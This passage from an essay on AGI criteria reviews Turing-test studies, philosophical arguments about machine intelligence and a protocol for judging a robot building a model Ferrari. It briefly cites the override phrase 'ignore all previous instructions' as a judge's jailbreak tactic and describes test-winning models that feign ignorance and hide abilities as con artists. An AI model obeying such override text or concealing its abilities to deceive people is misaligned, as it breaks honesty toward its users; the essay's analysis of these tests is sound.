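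Most judges made poor use of their few questions. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to override a model's instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because the models' training data contain many descriptions of such things. Judges did better when they picked as human the witness who didn't know something that any AI should know.

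Students were somewhat harder to fool than Prolific workers, possibly because they could ask each other about campus life. Even so, they judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be the human, over a fellow student, in 69% of games. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made judges consistently more accurate. This is mild evidence that expert judges would not do much better, though students who use ChatGPT every day may not know much about how it fails.

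For the 15-minute version, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more people from Prolific and made every game run its full length. The median chat had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead, and the lower win rate could have come from either the extra time or the change of model. LLaMa is the better comparison because it had a persona prompt and Prolific judges in both versions. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%. The drop could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.11), so tripling the time may have helped the judges a little or not at all.

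### What the counts establish

If judges had been guessing at random, GPT-4.5 would have won about 127 of its 254 games with a persona, with a standard deviation of √(254 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 8. It actually won 185, more than seven standard deviations higher, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Each judge met this version of GPT-4.5 at most once, so a few gullible people could not have produced the result by playing repeatedly.

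A win rate of 73% also means that the judges were not guessing. They could tell the model and the person apart but mistook which was which. A bettor on Manifold's Turing-test market noticed that they would have done better choosing at random. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model matched judges' expectations of a person better than the people did. They acknowledge that giving the human witnesses a persona too, which they did not do, might have made the results more even.

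LLaMa's result depends more on the rule for passing. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, but failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. For example, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games (42%) among Prolific workers. That is not significantly below half, so it passed with those judges, but it would have failed with the same win rate over twice as many games.

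A better rule is to set a margin in advance. Organisers might require the whole 95% interval for a machine's win rate to lie above 40%. Passing would then take evidence that the machine wins at least close to half its games, so it could not pass merely because too few games were played. GPT-4.5 with a persona easily meets this requirement. LLaMa meets it on the combined five-minute figures but not among the students, where it won 49 of 108 games and the interval runs from 36% to 55%.

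Even a clear pass applies only to the kind of judge who took part. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave 557 pairs of these chats to automated judges. The human judges were right in 55% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, in 89%. The persona prompt lowered Claude's accuracy from 96% to 59% but made little difference to GPTZero's. The transcripts therefore contained plenty of evidence that people missed, and organisers of future tests should state whether judges may use such tools.

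### Thirty-six games in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish than in English because its training data contain much less Finnish. In May 2026 they ran 36 three-party games with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but every participant was also answering another judge's questions at the same time, and the typical judge asked only five questions.

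Segersven and Henttonen also avoided the problem of who deserves credit for the prompt by describing the experiment to the model and asking it to suggest one. The model's prompt described a young Finnish adult who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. The researchers then added an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer, which removed one clue that judges might have used.

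At the end of their games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The model passed under the researchers' preregistered rule because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Of the 33 judges who reached a decision, 17 (52%) were right, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 68%. That result is consistent with guessing, but also with an ability to spot the machine nearly two times in three.

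A test this small favours the machine. With 36 verdicts, a conventional significance test can distinguish the judges' performance from guessing only if at least 25 verdicts are right. If judges could in fact spot the machine 60% of the time, it would still pass in 84% of such experiments. If they could spot it 70% of the time, it would pass in 39%. Researchers need about 200 games to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true rate of 60%. Wellyanto and colleagues were more cautious about their small samples. When their system beat one author's friends at imitating that author in 7 of 10 rounds, they described the figure as merely suggestive.

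In the Finnish data, judges also gave a verdict after every question, which provides firmer evidence. Of these 178 verdicts, 66 were right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. Averaged over the judges, the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones was −0.03, with an interval from roughly −0.21 to 0.15. The judges are therefore unlikely to have had a large undetected ability to spot the machine, at least with the questions they asked.

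The judges used methods rather than simply guessing, but the good and bad methods roughly cancelled out. In 23 verdicts they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and only two of those verdicts were right, because the model usually wrote the more colloquial answer. Verdicts based on the known limits of language models were right more often than wrong. Judges who knew that colloquial Finnish was misleading might well identify the same model, which is a reason to train judges before a test and to distrust a pass that nobody has repeated.

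### Speech, and the two-hour condition

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected 2,968 judgments from 397 listeners. The listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, and took real people for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well, but voice was still a serious weakness, and their rhythm, stress and emotional expression gave them away. Listeners who were more familiar with AI judged more accurately, unlike in Jones and Bergen's text games. The most experienced were right 79% of the time and the least experienced 64%.

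Those listeners heard conversations that mostly lasted 20 to 60 seconds, and they could not ask questions. The researchers had also discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was a machine. These conditions helped the machines, so their failure is convincing. The result applies only to systems from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

None of these experiments satisfies the strong question or question 11861. The Finnish games came closest in length, but they lasted less than two hours, used only text and had judges with no special knowledge of AI. Temtsin and colleagues deliberately excluded computer scientists from the games with a machine. In May 2026 Jones and Bergen still listed tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, as future work. A bettor on Manifold's market doubted that anyone was planning a high-quality test.

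The time required may be part of the reason. Two hundred two-hour games would take 400 hours from expert judges and another 400 from the human witnesses. The strong question requires only one demonstration, so organisers could run far fewer games, but Metaculus staff would then have to decide whether the machine had passed or succeeded by chance.

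## What passing a Turing test does and does not show

If a machine passed a two-hour test with expert judges, that would settle the empirical question of whether a machine can pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates this from the conceptual question of whether a pass would show thought or intelligence. Shieber (2004) compares the inference from passing to intelligence with measuring a length. If nobody can distinguish a rod's length from that of an object known to be a metre long, the rod is a metre long too. Likewise, if nobody can distinguish a machine from an intelligent person in the relevant properties, the machine is intelligent. The difficulty is isolating those properties. This is easy for a rod's length, but a conversation also reflects someone's upbringing, manners and typing habits.

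Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Judges who may ask anything cannot tell the machine from a person.
2. If such judges cannot tell, the machine can respond sensibly to whatever anyone might type, including questions that nobody asked.
3. Anything that can respond sensibly to whatever anyone might type is intelligent.
4. Therefore the machine is intelligent.

A claim of AGI depends mainly on premise 2, which links performance in one conversation to a wide range of abilities. Premise 3 matters more for judging whether the machine thinks.

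### Premise 1: judges cannot tell the machine from a person

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, the computer scientists Hayes and Ford object that nobody can establish that a machine is indistinguishable from a person. Psychology students learn early not to design an experiment that aims to detect nothing. If judges find no difference between a machine and a person, there may be none, or the judges may have asked the wrong questions. Their example comes from Turing's original game, in which a judge tries to tell a man from a woman. Linguistic research had found that American women use a wider range of colour words than men, so a judge who knew this would listen for words like "crimson". Later research might supply another clue, and no judge can try everything.

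Jones and Bergen answer this complaint. Their judges usually spotted ELIZA, so the test could detect a machine, and GPT-4.5 with a persona won significantly more than half its games, which is a positive finding. That deals with the statistical problem, but better questions might still have exposed the model. GPTZero's success with the same chats shows that there were differences to find, so the result supports premise 1 only for judges like those in the study.

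The psychologist Robert French thought that the right questions would always expose a machine. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990), he suggests asking both candidates to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, how plausible "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear, and how good a radio is as a musical instrument. The judge asks ordinary people the same questions before the test, then picks as human the candidate whose answers are closer to their average. Most people would find "Flugblogs" an awful name for a cereal and "Flugly" a rather sweet one for a bear, because the sounds call up other words, such as "blob" and "cuddly".

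French argues that people build up mental associations over a lifetime in a human body. Someone exactly like us but with eyes on their knees would think differently about crawling and crowded hallways, and a judge could detect this from typed answers. French (2000) maintains in *Peeking behind the screen* that no computer without human experience of the world could pass a rigorous test. Some language models have passed a Turing test without a body or childhood, which counts against that prediction. This is probably because people write a great deal about things like teddy bears and breakfast cereals, so models can learn many human associations from text. But Jones and Bergen's judges did not survey people's associations beforehand, and a judge who did, as French proposed, might still identify the model.

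A poor result on a Turing test is very weak evidence of low ability. French accepts that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but he objects that an intelligent machine could easily fail. He imagines islanders who know no flying animal except the seagull, and who certify that something flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and albatrosses fly, but they fail this test. Similarly, in the five-minute games, GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o could answer difficult exam questions and ELIZA could only look for keywords and turn the judge's words around.

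### Premise 2: a machine that passes can respond to anything

In a 1985 chapter, "Can Machines Think?", the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended inferring general ability from a few questions. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, reported Dennett's view that people had misunderstood and misused the Turing test. Dennett argued that a short test can stand in for a long list of abilities if nothing could pass it without having many of the abilities it leaves out. In his example, a city counts as great if, on a day chosen at random, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A place that offers all four will almost certainly offer much else, though these four things don't themselves make a city great.

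In an open-ended Turing test, a judge might tell the machine a joke and ask it to explain whether the joke is funny or sad. A good answer requires command of the language, some knowledge of how people behave, and an idea of what the character in the joke has overlooked. Dennett thought this made an unrestricted test very demanding, and that limiting the topics would ruin it.

He also saw that a small town could cheat by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. AI developers, unlike towns, have a reason to cheat on their test. *The flawed Turing test*, a forum post, applies Goodhart's law to the problem and predicts that the first machine to pass will probably lack whatever quality the test is supposed to measure.

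Hayes and Ford call a machine built to win a Turing test "an artificial con artist". To beat a human rival, it would have to keep track of the impression it was making, hide any inhuman talents and make the person seem mechanical. They compare hiding a machine's strengths to gluing feathers onto an aeroplane. One Loebner Prize winner mistyped words on purpose and then corrected them at human speed. Some judges in the contest took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

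Jones and Bergen's results support this complaint. Their persona prompt asked for slang, and judges explaining their verdicts cited linguistic style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%) most often, and knowledge or reasoning much less. A model that knows far more than its judge also has to feign ignorance, because its knowledge may give it away.

The strongest evidence is that the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The model had the same knowledge and capacity to reason in both cases, so a test of general ability should have given similar scores. One can reply that keeping up a character is also an ability, and that ELIZA could not have used such a prompt at all. That is a fair reason to treat a pass as evidence of fluent and flexible language use, but premise 2 requires much more.

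Ben Bergen, Jones's co-author, told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". He thinks Turing had mathematical and logical abilities in mind instead. French had reached a similar view of what the test detects, though he expected machines to fail it.

These games don't refute Dennett, because few judges attempted the kind of interrogation he meant. But his version of the test now has a different problem. Hard questions used to expose machines because they knew less than people and couldn't answer, whereas today a machine may reveal itself by answering too well, so it does better to answer badly. A judge who wants to know what a system can do would learn more by not requiring it to pass as human and grading its answers. The format does have one advantage over a fixed benchmark, as Jones and Bergen point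 out, because judges can change their questions as they go to probe a weakness.

### Premise 3: sensible answers require intelligence

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that would respond sensibly to anything and still have "the intelligence of a toaster". A huge team of programmers first lists every possible hour-long conversation in which at least one party makes only sensible remarks. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each new sentence from the judge, it picks again from the conversations that match the whole exchange so far. A programmer thought of every clever reply beforehand. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

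Block argues that people already take method into account when they judge intelligence, in reply to the possible objection that he has given "intelligent" a new meaning. His example is a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until someone discovers his method.

The usual reply to Block is that his machine could not physically exist. Block himself calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that this doesn't matter, because premise 3 is a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave the same answer in 2026, in the comments under Daily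 Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

Block's answer works against anyone who defines intelligence as sensible conversation. A judge testing a real machine has the more practical question of whether it could be working from stored answers, which depends on how many it would need. Block also describes a more compact version of his machine that stores a single reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. Even for a five-minute game in which the judge sends four sentences, this version would need about 10⁶⁰ replies, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. LLaMa-3.1-405B has only about 4 × 10¹¹ adjustable numbers, so it can't be such a machine.

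A machine that passes the test could still rely on stored answers some of the time. Block suggests that a machine combining a small stock of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, who get bored and distracted in a long test. Such a machine would do best at small talk, because the questions are predictable. Stored answers are a much less likely explanation for a pass if the test includes odd questions or long conversations that refer back to earlier remarks.

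In 1980, John Searle argued that running a program can't be enough for understanding. In his thought experiment, the Chinese room, a man who speaks English but no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers that a native speaker might have written, without understanding any of it. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules.

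According to the systems reply, the man is one part of a system that includes the rules and his notes, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, objects that the man's own ignorance proves little, since in cases of multiple personality one personality may be unaware of another. The two sides disagree about whether a system can understand something when the part carrying out the rules does not. More conversation with the room can't settle this, because both sides expect it to give the same answers.

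Searle's Chinese room argument matters less to whether machines have reached AGI than to whether they have minds. A room that could draft contracts and diagnose illnesses as well as a professional would have those abilities even if nothing in it understood Chinese.

### The *Nature* comment and its critics

In February 2026 *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, David Danks and Leon Bergen. It starts from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". It grants that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but holds that people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it.

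Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes a standard for general intelligence based on breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design or superhuman ability. The evidence falls into three levels. The lowest, basic literacy and adequate conversation, is roughly what a Turing test requires. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. According to Johnson, the researchers who set this standard concluded that the best language models had reached the first two levels.

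This argument is better than one based on a Turing test alone, because most of the evidence comes from tasks that humanlike small talk would not help with. But olympiad problems are still a selection of tasks. Testing the definition as written would require listing human cognitive tasks and sampling from that list.

Chen and colleagues also answered a series of objections, which Daily Nous quotes. One objection is that models make things up, and Chen and colleagues replied that people have false memories and often assert them confidently. Another is that models need far more training data than a child, and they replied that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one year. A third is that models act only when someone prompts them, and they replied that the same was true of the Oracle of Delphi.

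Philosophers on Daily Nous were not satisfied with the comment. Elisa Freschi argued that models make different kinds of mistakes from people, and another respondent added that a professor can usually say where their own knowledge is shaky. Will Conner objected that the comment asserted, without argument, that general intelligence does not include forming new goals. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper from the same month, gives the comment some support by arguing that failures on seemingly obvious tasks do not by themselves rule out general intelligence. It also warns that excellent results on one type of task do not guarantee ability on others.

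The comment's main argument is that fairness requires judging machines by the same standard as people. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and often on less evidence than we have about language models. Maudlin replied that background knowledge can justify different standards. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but should look harder after learning that many people are making convincing imitations. This is the strongest of the replies, because a machine can have one ability without others that accompany it in people, as Deep Blue did. It is a reason to demand more varied evidence from machines, though Maudlin doubts that output alone could ever be enough.

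*Nature* later printed replies, including Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026), which argues that people and language models are not two comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, but engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. He would accept that a system had AGI only if its behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism could explain.

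That standard is too strict, because people would also fail it if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely. We can also know that a model predicts text without knowing how it solves a particular problem, and Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers do not understand why their methods worked so well.

The other reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), was by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object that the comment replaces an older idea of AGI, which stressed flexible and reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, with success on tests that developers can prepare for. They also play down early AI solutions to open mathematical problems, some of which had remained open because few people had worked on them. That explanation does not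 fit the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, which concerned some of the most studied equations in mathematics.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues agree with Block that the same behaviour can come from different processes. Their example is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models still gave confident answers. This is a real weakness, but it isn't a reason to stop judging by behaviour, because overconfidence is itself behaviour and the researchers found it by recording more than the final rating.

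Daniel Story, another philosopher on Daily Nous, found a problem in the comment's definition. Chen and colleagues describe AGI by what humans can do, but they call it anthropocentric to demand control of a body, which critics say some human cognitive tasks involve. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, describes a related slip between "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence". A disembodied alien that answered every question correctly would be intelligent, as the comment says, but it might still be unable to do many things that people do every day.

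## The robot assembly test: the kit and how to judge an attempt

The second criterion in the strong Metaculus question is to assemble a model Ferrari, so a system without a body would fail, however intelligent it was. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* preserves the February 2026 wording, which requires "general robotic capabilities" of the type able to build the car. No other criterion in either Metaculus question involves handling objects. A judge therefore needs to decide whether a test of general intelligence should require a body, and how to tell whether a robot has built the car.

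### Whether to require a body

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued around 1990 that a typed conversation covers too little of what people can do. His Total Turing Test requires a machine to deal with both objects and words as people do, though it need not look human. Harnad's main concern was meaning. A dictionary explains words with other words, so someone who knew no Chinese could study a Chinese dictionary forever without learning what any entry refers to. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He thought a machine's words could have meaning for it only if it could also recognise and handle the things they name, and he expected it would need these abilities even to pass Turing's typed test.

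GPT-4.5 has never handled anything, so its success in five-minute games counts against that last expectation. Harnad's wider point is easier to see in the model car's manual, Agora Models' *The Legendary 1970s F1 Ferrari*. One step is to tighten a screw "but not excessively", because the part it holds has to move a little. A language model can explain this step well, but we can only tell whether it knows how tight is too tight by having it turn the screwdriver.

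A simpler argument for requiring a body is that much human work is physical. Even a very hard exam is little help in predicting when machines could replace builders, nurses and mechanics.

Turing, by contrast, wanted a test that kept physical and intellectual abilities apart. He thought a machine could be educated without legs or eyes, and he gave the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. Hassabis's definition is also restricted to cognitive tasks. Manual skill can't be necessary for intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking was almost completely paralysed for decades and couldn't have fitted a wheel to the Ferrari, but nobody doubted his intelligence. Hawking had learned to use his hands as a child, but children with some forms of spinal muscular atrophy never walk and have very weak arms, and their intelligence usually develops normally.

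The task is still relevant despite that argument, because much of model-building is mental. The builder has to read diagrams, choose between similar screws and notice when something has gone wrong. A paralysed expert could do all this while directing someone else's hands. A machine could take the same test by watching through cameras and directing a person who adds no judgement of their own, so its lack of a body wouldn't excuse a failure.

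Barnett's criterion requires more than this. Someone else may equip the system with actuators, but the system must control them itself. People often regard such control as mere dexterity, perhaps because it takes them so little effort. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at perception and movement. The criterion is therefore fair for anyone who uses "AGI" to mean a machine that can do the full range of human work. Someone who accepts Hassabis's definition can reasonably reject the criterion, but should say so before a robot succeeds or fails.

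### What is in the kit

The model is a copy of the Formula 1 car that Gilles Villeneuve drove in 1979. According to Scalemates' *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979*, the publisher DeAgostini released it in 2014 as a part-work, sold in instalments of a few parts each. Centauria and then Agora Models later sold it. Agora's manuals divide the assembly into 112 stages, grouped in 12 packs.

The 12 manuals contain 717 numbered steps and list about 490 parts and 230 screws, including spares. The car gets its bodywork at stage 100, after 636 steps, about 450 parts and at most 209 screws. The remaining stages supply wet-weather tyres, a larger rear wing, magnetic hubcaps and stands for displaying the body separately. Agora Models presents the tyre change as optional, so stage 100 is a sensible end point.

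The builder has to tell similar screws apart. At stage 9 the builder receives a sample card with 16 types, labelled A to P. Types D and G are both black, round-headed and 5 mm long, and their diameters differ by 0.2 mm. Types J and N have the same size, colour and head but different threads, because J cuts its own groove in plastic while N fits a metal hole threaded at the factory. Agora Models describes the card as showing all the types in the model, but the last pack introduces types R, S and T.

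Many other parts press or snap together without screws. The builder also needs tweezers, files, pliers, a sharp knife and several kinds of glue. The builder first cuts out paper-thin decals, soaks them in warm water for about 30 seconds and slides them onto the front spoiler, where they need several hours to dry. Plastic glue doesn't stick to chrome, so the builder then scrapes the chrome off the spoiler's edges without scratching the rest.

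### Four pieces of work

At stage 7 the builder presses six small trumpets, the air intakes, onto one side of the engine. They look alike but increase in height, and their identifying numbers are printed on the packaging, not on the parts. If a helper tips them into a tray, the robot has to tell them apart by height. It also has to push each trumpet into a tight hole without touching the mesh on top, which bends easily. For the trumpets on the other side, Agora Models tells builders who feel resistance to widen the hole with a file or drill bit rather than use force. A robot needs some sense of touch, or a good substitute, to detect that resistance.

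Stages 14 and 15 connect the spark plugs. The builder checks the length of the flexible leads, trims any that are too long, and widens one end of each with a cocktail stick, going no deeper than 2 mm. Twelve leads then run from the distributor to the engine, in front of the trumpets and below a flange. Fitting them all to the engine is a single numbered step in the manual, and the builder needs a numbered photograph as well as the text to tell which lead goes where. Flexible leads are awkward for a robot because they change shape when it lets go, and a fitted lead can get in the way of the next.

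At stage 88, two springs hold the exhaust pipes. To fit the short one, the builder hooks one end over a pin on a small plate, stretches the spring over the pipe and hooks the other end over a second pin. This takes two hands, or one hand and a good clamp, because the spring pulls back. For builders who find this too fiddly, Agora Models suggests taking the plate off, fitting the spring and putting the plate back. If a robot failed at the first method and then chose the second, that would be better evidence of general ability than getting the spring on first time.

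The right rear suspension, at stage 72, tests whether the builder checks the instructions for errors. The text says that three type D screws fix it to the car, as on the left. But the left side used type G screws, and stage 71 supplies four more of those, so the D is almost certainly a misprint. A person who tried the slightly thicker D screw would probably feel that something was wrong, look back at the previous stage and find the answer. A robot that followed every sentence literally could damage the hole. Agora Models also ends its instructions for the left suspension by asking builders to check their work and "make any changes necessary".

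The build also requires planning ahead. Builders need to read the instructions for stages 98 to 100 before starting any of them, because the bodywork needed for stage 98 arrives with stage 100. They fit the rear wing at stage 78, remove it ten stages later to make room for the exhaust, and then put it back. Some instructions are written for human hands. Agora Models tells builders to seat the wing by using a hand as a lever between it and the suspension, so a robot with differently shaped grippers would have to find another way.

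### How small error rates add up

The steps in the manual vary too much in size to be a good unit for measuring reliability. Some only involve looking at a picture, while others involve a dozen actions. A better unit is the operation, a single action that can go wrong, such as placing a part, driving a screw or cutting a lead. Placing 450 parts and driving about 200 screws makes about 650 operations. With cutting, gluing, hooking and temporary removals, 1,000 is a reasonable round figure for the total.

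If a robot performs each operation correctly with probability p, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the car, its chance of finishing a 1,000-operation build is p¹⁰⁰⁰. At 99.9% reliability this is 37%. At 99%, which would look excellent in a short video, it is about 0.004%, or one build in 23,000. To finish nine times out of ten, the robot would have to average no more than one mistake in about 9,500 operations.

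No human builder is that reliable. People drop screws, fit parts backwards and start again. In a manual for another car, Agora Models recommends a magnet for finding screws on the floor and a little soap or oil for screws that are too tight. If a robot makes a mistake in a fraction e of its operations and repairs a fraction r of those mistakes before they ruin anything, its chance of finishing is (1 − e(1 − r))¹⁰⁰⁰.

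| Mistakes per operation | Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | None | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 99% | 61% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% |

A robot that makes about 50 mistakes per attempt but repairs nearly all of them is more likely to finish than one that averages a single mistake and can't repair it. A judge should therefore not count mistakes against a robot that corrects them.

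The formula treats mistakes as independent, but real ones often have a common cause. A bent gripper might spoil ten operations in a row, then none for hours after the robot straightens it. This clustering makes a perfect run more likely than the formula predicts. It also makes repairs harder, because a robot that can't see a pin will probably miss it on the second and third tries too.

Some mistakes can't be undone, such as cutting a lead too short or gluing a part at the wrong angle. At stage 90, Agora Models warns builders not to try fitting the two halves of a side panel together before mounting them on the car, because separating them could damage them. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 operations are irreversible and the robot gets each of these right 99% of the time. Even if it repaired every other mistake perfectly, it would finish only about 60% of its builds. The robot therefore needs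 to take more care with irreversible operations, as people do when they measure twice before cutting.

A robot also has to notice a mistake before it can fix it. Nearly every stage in the manual ends with a photograph of the finished work, so the builder gets about a hundred chances to compare its own work with the photograph. Two swapped trumpets are easy to fix at the end of stage 7, but by stage 100 they are under the ignition leads, the fuel lines and the bodywork.

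### Reading the criterion

The test requires "general robotic capabilities, of the type able to" build the car, so the car is only an example of what the system can do. A robot that could build only this Ferrari would be as narrow as Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

This matters most if the developer has trained the robot on the kit. Training on the manuals is fine, since the criterion gives the system its instructions anyway. The wording also doesn't forbid training on the assembly itself, whether from recordings of people building the same car or from thousands of simulated attempts. But after that kind of training, a judge who sees only the finished car can't tell a general skill from a rehearsed routine, and should ask the same system to build part of an unfamiliar kit of similar difficulty. If it can't, it doesn't have the general capabilities that the criterion requires.

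The word "autonomously" rules out teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Even a few minutes of this in several days should disqualify a build, because correcting a few mistakes can change the result. A robot that is 99% reliable makes about ten mistakes in 1,000 operations. An operator who fixed those ten would do only about 1% of the work but turn a near-certain failure into a finished car. Spoken hints such as "wrong screw" should also disqualify a build, because noticing the mistake is often the hard part.

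A fair rule is that human helpers may bring whole packs of parts and open the packaging, but may not sort or select anything. A disabled hobbyist might also need someone to set an unopened pack on the bench. But a helper who hands over the right screw at the right moment has done part of the robot's task by reading the instructions and identifying the part. Helpers may also restart a motor or replace a worn gripper if they don't touch the model being built.

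"Appropriate actuators" lets developers choose any hardware. Two arms, six arms or a gripper with a built-in screwdriver would all be acceptable, and presumably so would cameras and touch sensors. Custom jigs, frames made to hold a particular part in position, are harder to judge. A small vice or a foam cradle is ordinary workshop equipment, but a block machined to the shape of this gearbox shows the system how the gearbox should sit. The judge should refuse such a block unless the system designed and made it from ordinary materials during the test, which would be impressive evidence in the system's favour.

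The sensible reading of "human-readable instructions" is the manual that human customers receive, with its photographs, arrows and misprints. Taken literally, the phrase could also include a 10,000-line list in plain English that told the robot how many millimetres to move each finger, which no hobbyist gets. A developer who rewrites the manual as text has interpreted the pictures for the robot, and one who corrects the error about the screw at stage 72 has done some of the robot's checking. A translation that keeps the pictures and the errors would be fine.

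Barnett doesn't say what "satisfactorily" means, but the manual provides objective tests. At stage 36 the builder presses the pedals with tweezers, and the springs should push them back. By the end of stage 48 the steering should work, and Agora Models describes the mechanism as "fully operational". The wheels should turn and the shock absorbers should compress. A missing wheel or a jammed steering column should count as a failure, but a crooked decal or a faint smear of glue shouldn't, since many human builders would leave one. Leftover screws aren't evidence of a mistake, because the kit includes spares. The criterion sets no time limit, so a slow robot can pass.

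"Or the equivalent" lets a developer use another model, which is useful because this one may be hard to buy. The substitute should be comparable in the length and variety of the work. A Lego car, the obvious candidate, would not be enough on its own. Lego's 1:8 Technic Ferrari Daytona SP3 has 3,778 pieces, several times as many as the 312 T4, but they fit together in a few standard ways and come apart without damage, and the builder never has to cut or glue anything or drive a screw into soft plastic. Building it unaided would show that a robot had remarkable planning and endurance, but not that it could judge the tightness of a screw or trim a lead.

 

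Robots in small Lego demonstrations are much further from passing the test. *The Robots Build Now, Too*, from the robotics company Generalist AI, shows a robot choosing, turning and attaching bricks by sight, but the company had tested it only on structures of three bricks.

The criterion requires only "a single demonstration" and doesn't limit how many failures may come first. A robot that completes one build in twenty has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts. That success would meet the criterion but provide little evidence of reliability, so the developer should disclose every attempt.

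A film assembled from the best parts of several builds should not count. Suppose a robot performs each operation correctly 99% of the time, and the build has 100 stages of ten operations each. The robot would get through a single stage about 90% of the time, so a developer who filmed each stage until it worked would need only about 111 takes to make a film that looked flawless. But the same robot would complete an unbroken build only about once in 23,000 attempts.

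### A protocol for judges

1. Register the attempt. The developer names the software version, the robot and the tools, lists any training on this kit or similar ones, and says how many attempts it will make.

2. Buy the kits independently. The judge obtains an unopened Ferrari and a second kit of similar difficulty, and keeps the second one secret until the day of the test.

3. Set up the bench. Helpers bring one pack at a time and leave the parts unsorted in their labelled packaging. The tools are ones that a hobbyist could buy, apart from the robot's own hands.

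4. Supply the manuals as published. The system gets all 12 at the start, so that it can read ahead.

5. Record everything without cuts. Even at five minutes a step, reaching stage 100 would take 53 hours, so the judge needs continuous video from several angles and a log of all network traffic to detect teleoperation. The attempt ends if a person touches the model or gives advice about the work.

6. Allow replacement parts on request. Human customers can ask for them too, but the system must notice the damage itself and identify the part it needs.

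7. Ask questions between packs. The system should be able to say what it has built, what it has corrected and what comes next, as the unified-system clause suggests.

8. Inspect as the work proceeds. The judge photographs each finished stage before later parts cover it. After stage 100, two experienced model-makers test the steering, pedals, wheels and suspension, and compare the car with several that people have built, without knowing which is the robot's.

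9. Start the second kit. The same software attempts at least one full pack, with no further training.

10. Publish the whole record, including failed attempts, repairs, replacement parts and the total time.

Metaculus could resolve the question on less evidence than this, since its wording requires neither a second kit nor a blind inspection. The uncut recording and the ban on human help are essential, because without them nobody can know whether the robot built the car itself.

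If the robot fails, the judge can repeat the failed stage with a person carrying out the system's instructions by hand. If the system now succeeds, it understood the task and lacked only the dexterity. But if it still tells the person to use a type D screw at stage 72 after hearing that the screw doesn't fit, improving the robot's dexterity won't fix the problem.

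## How close robots are to assembling the model car

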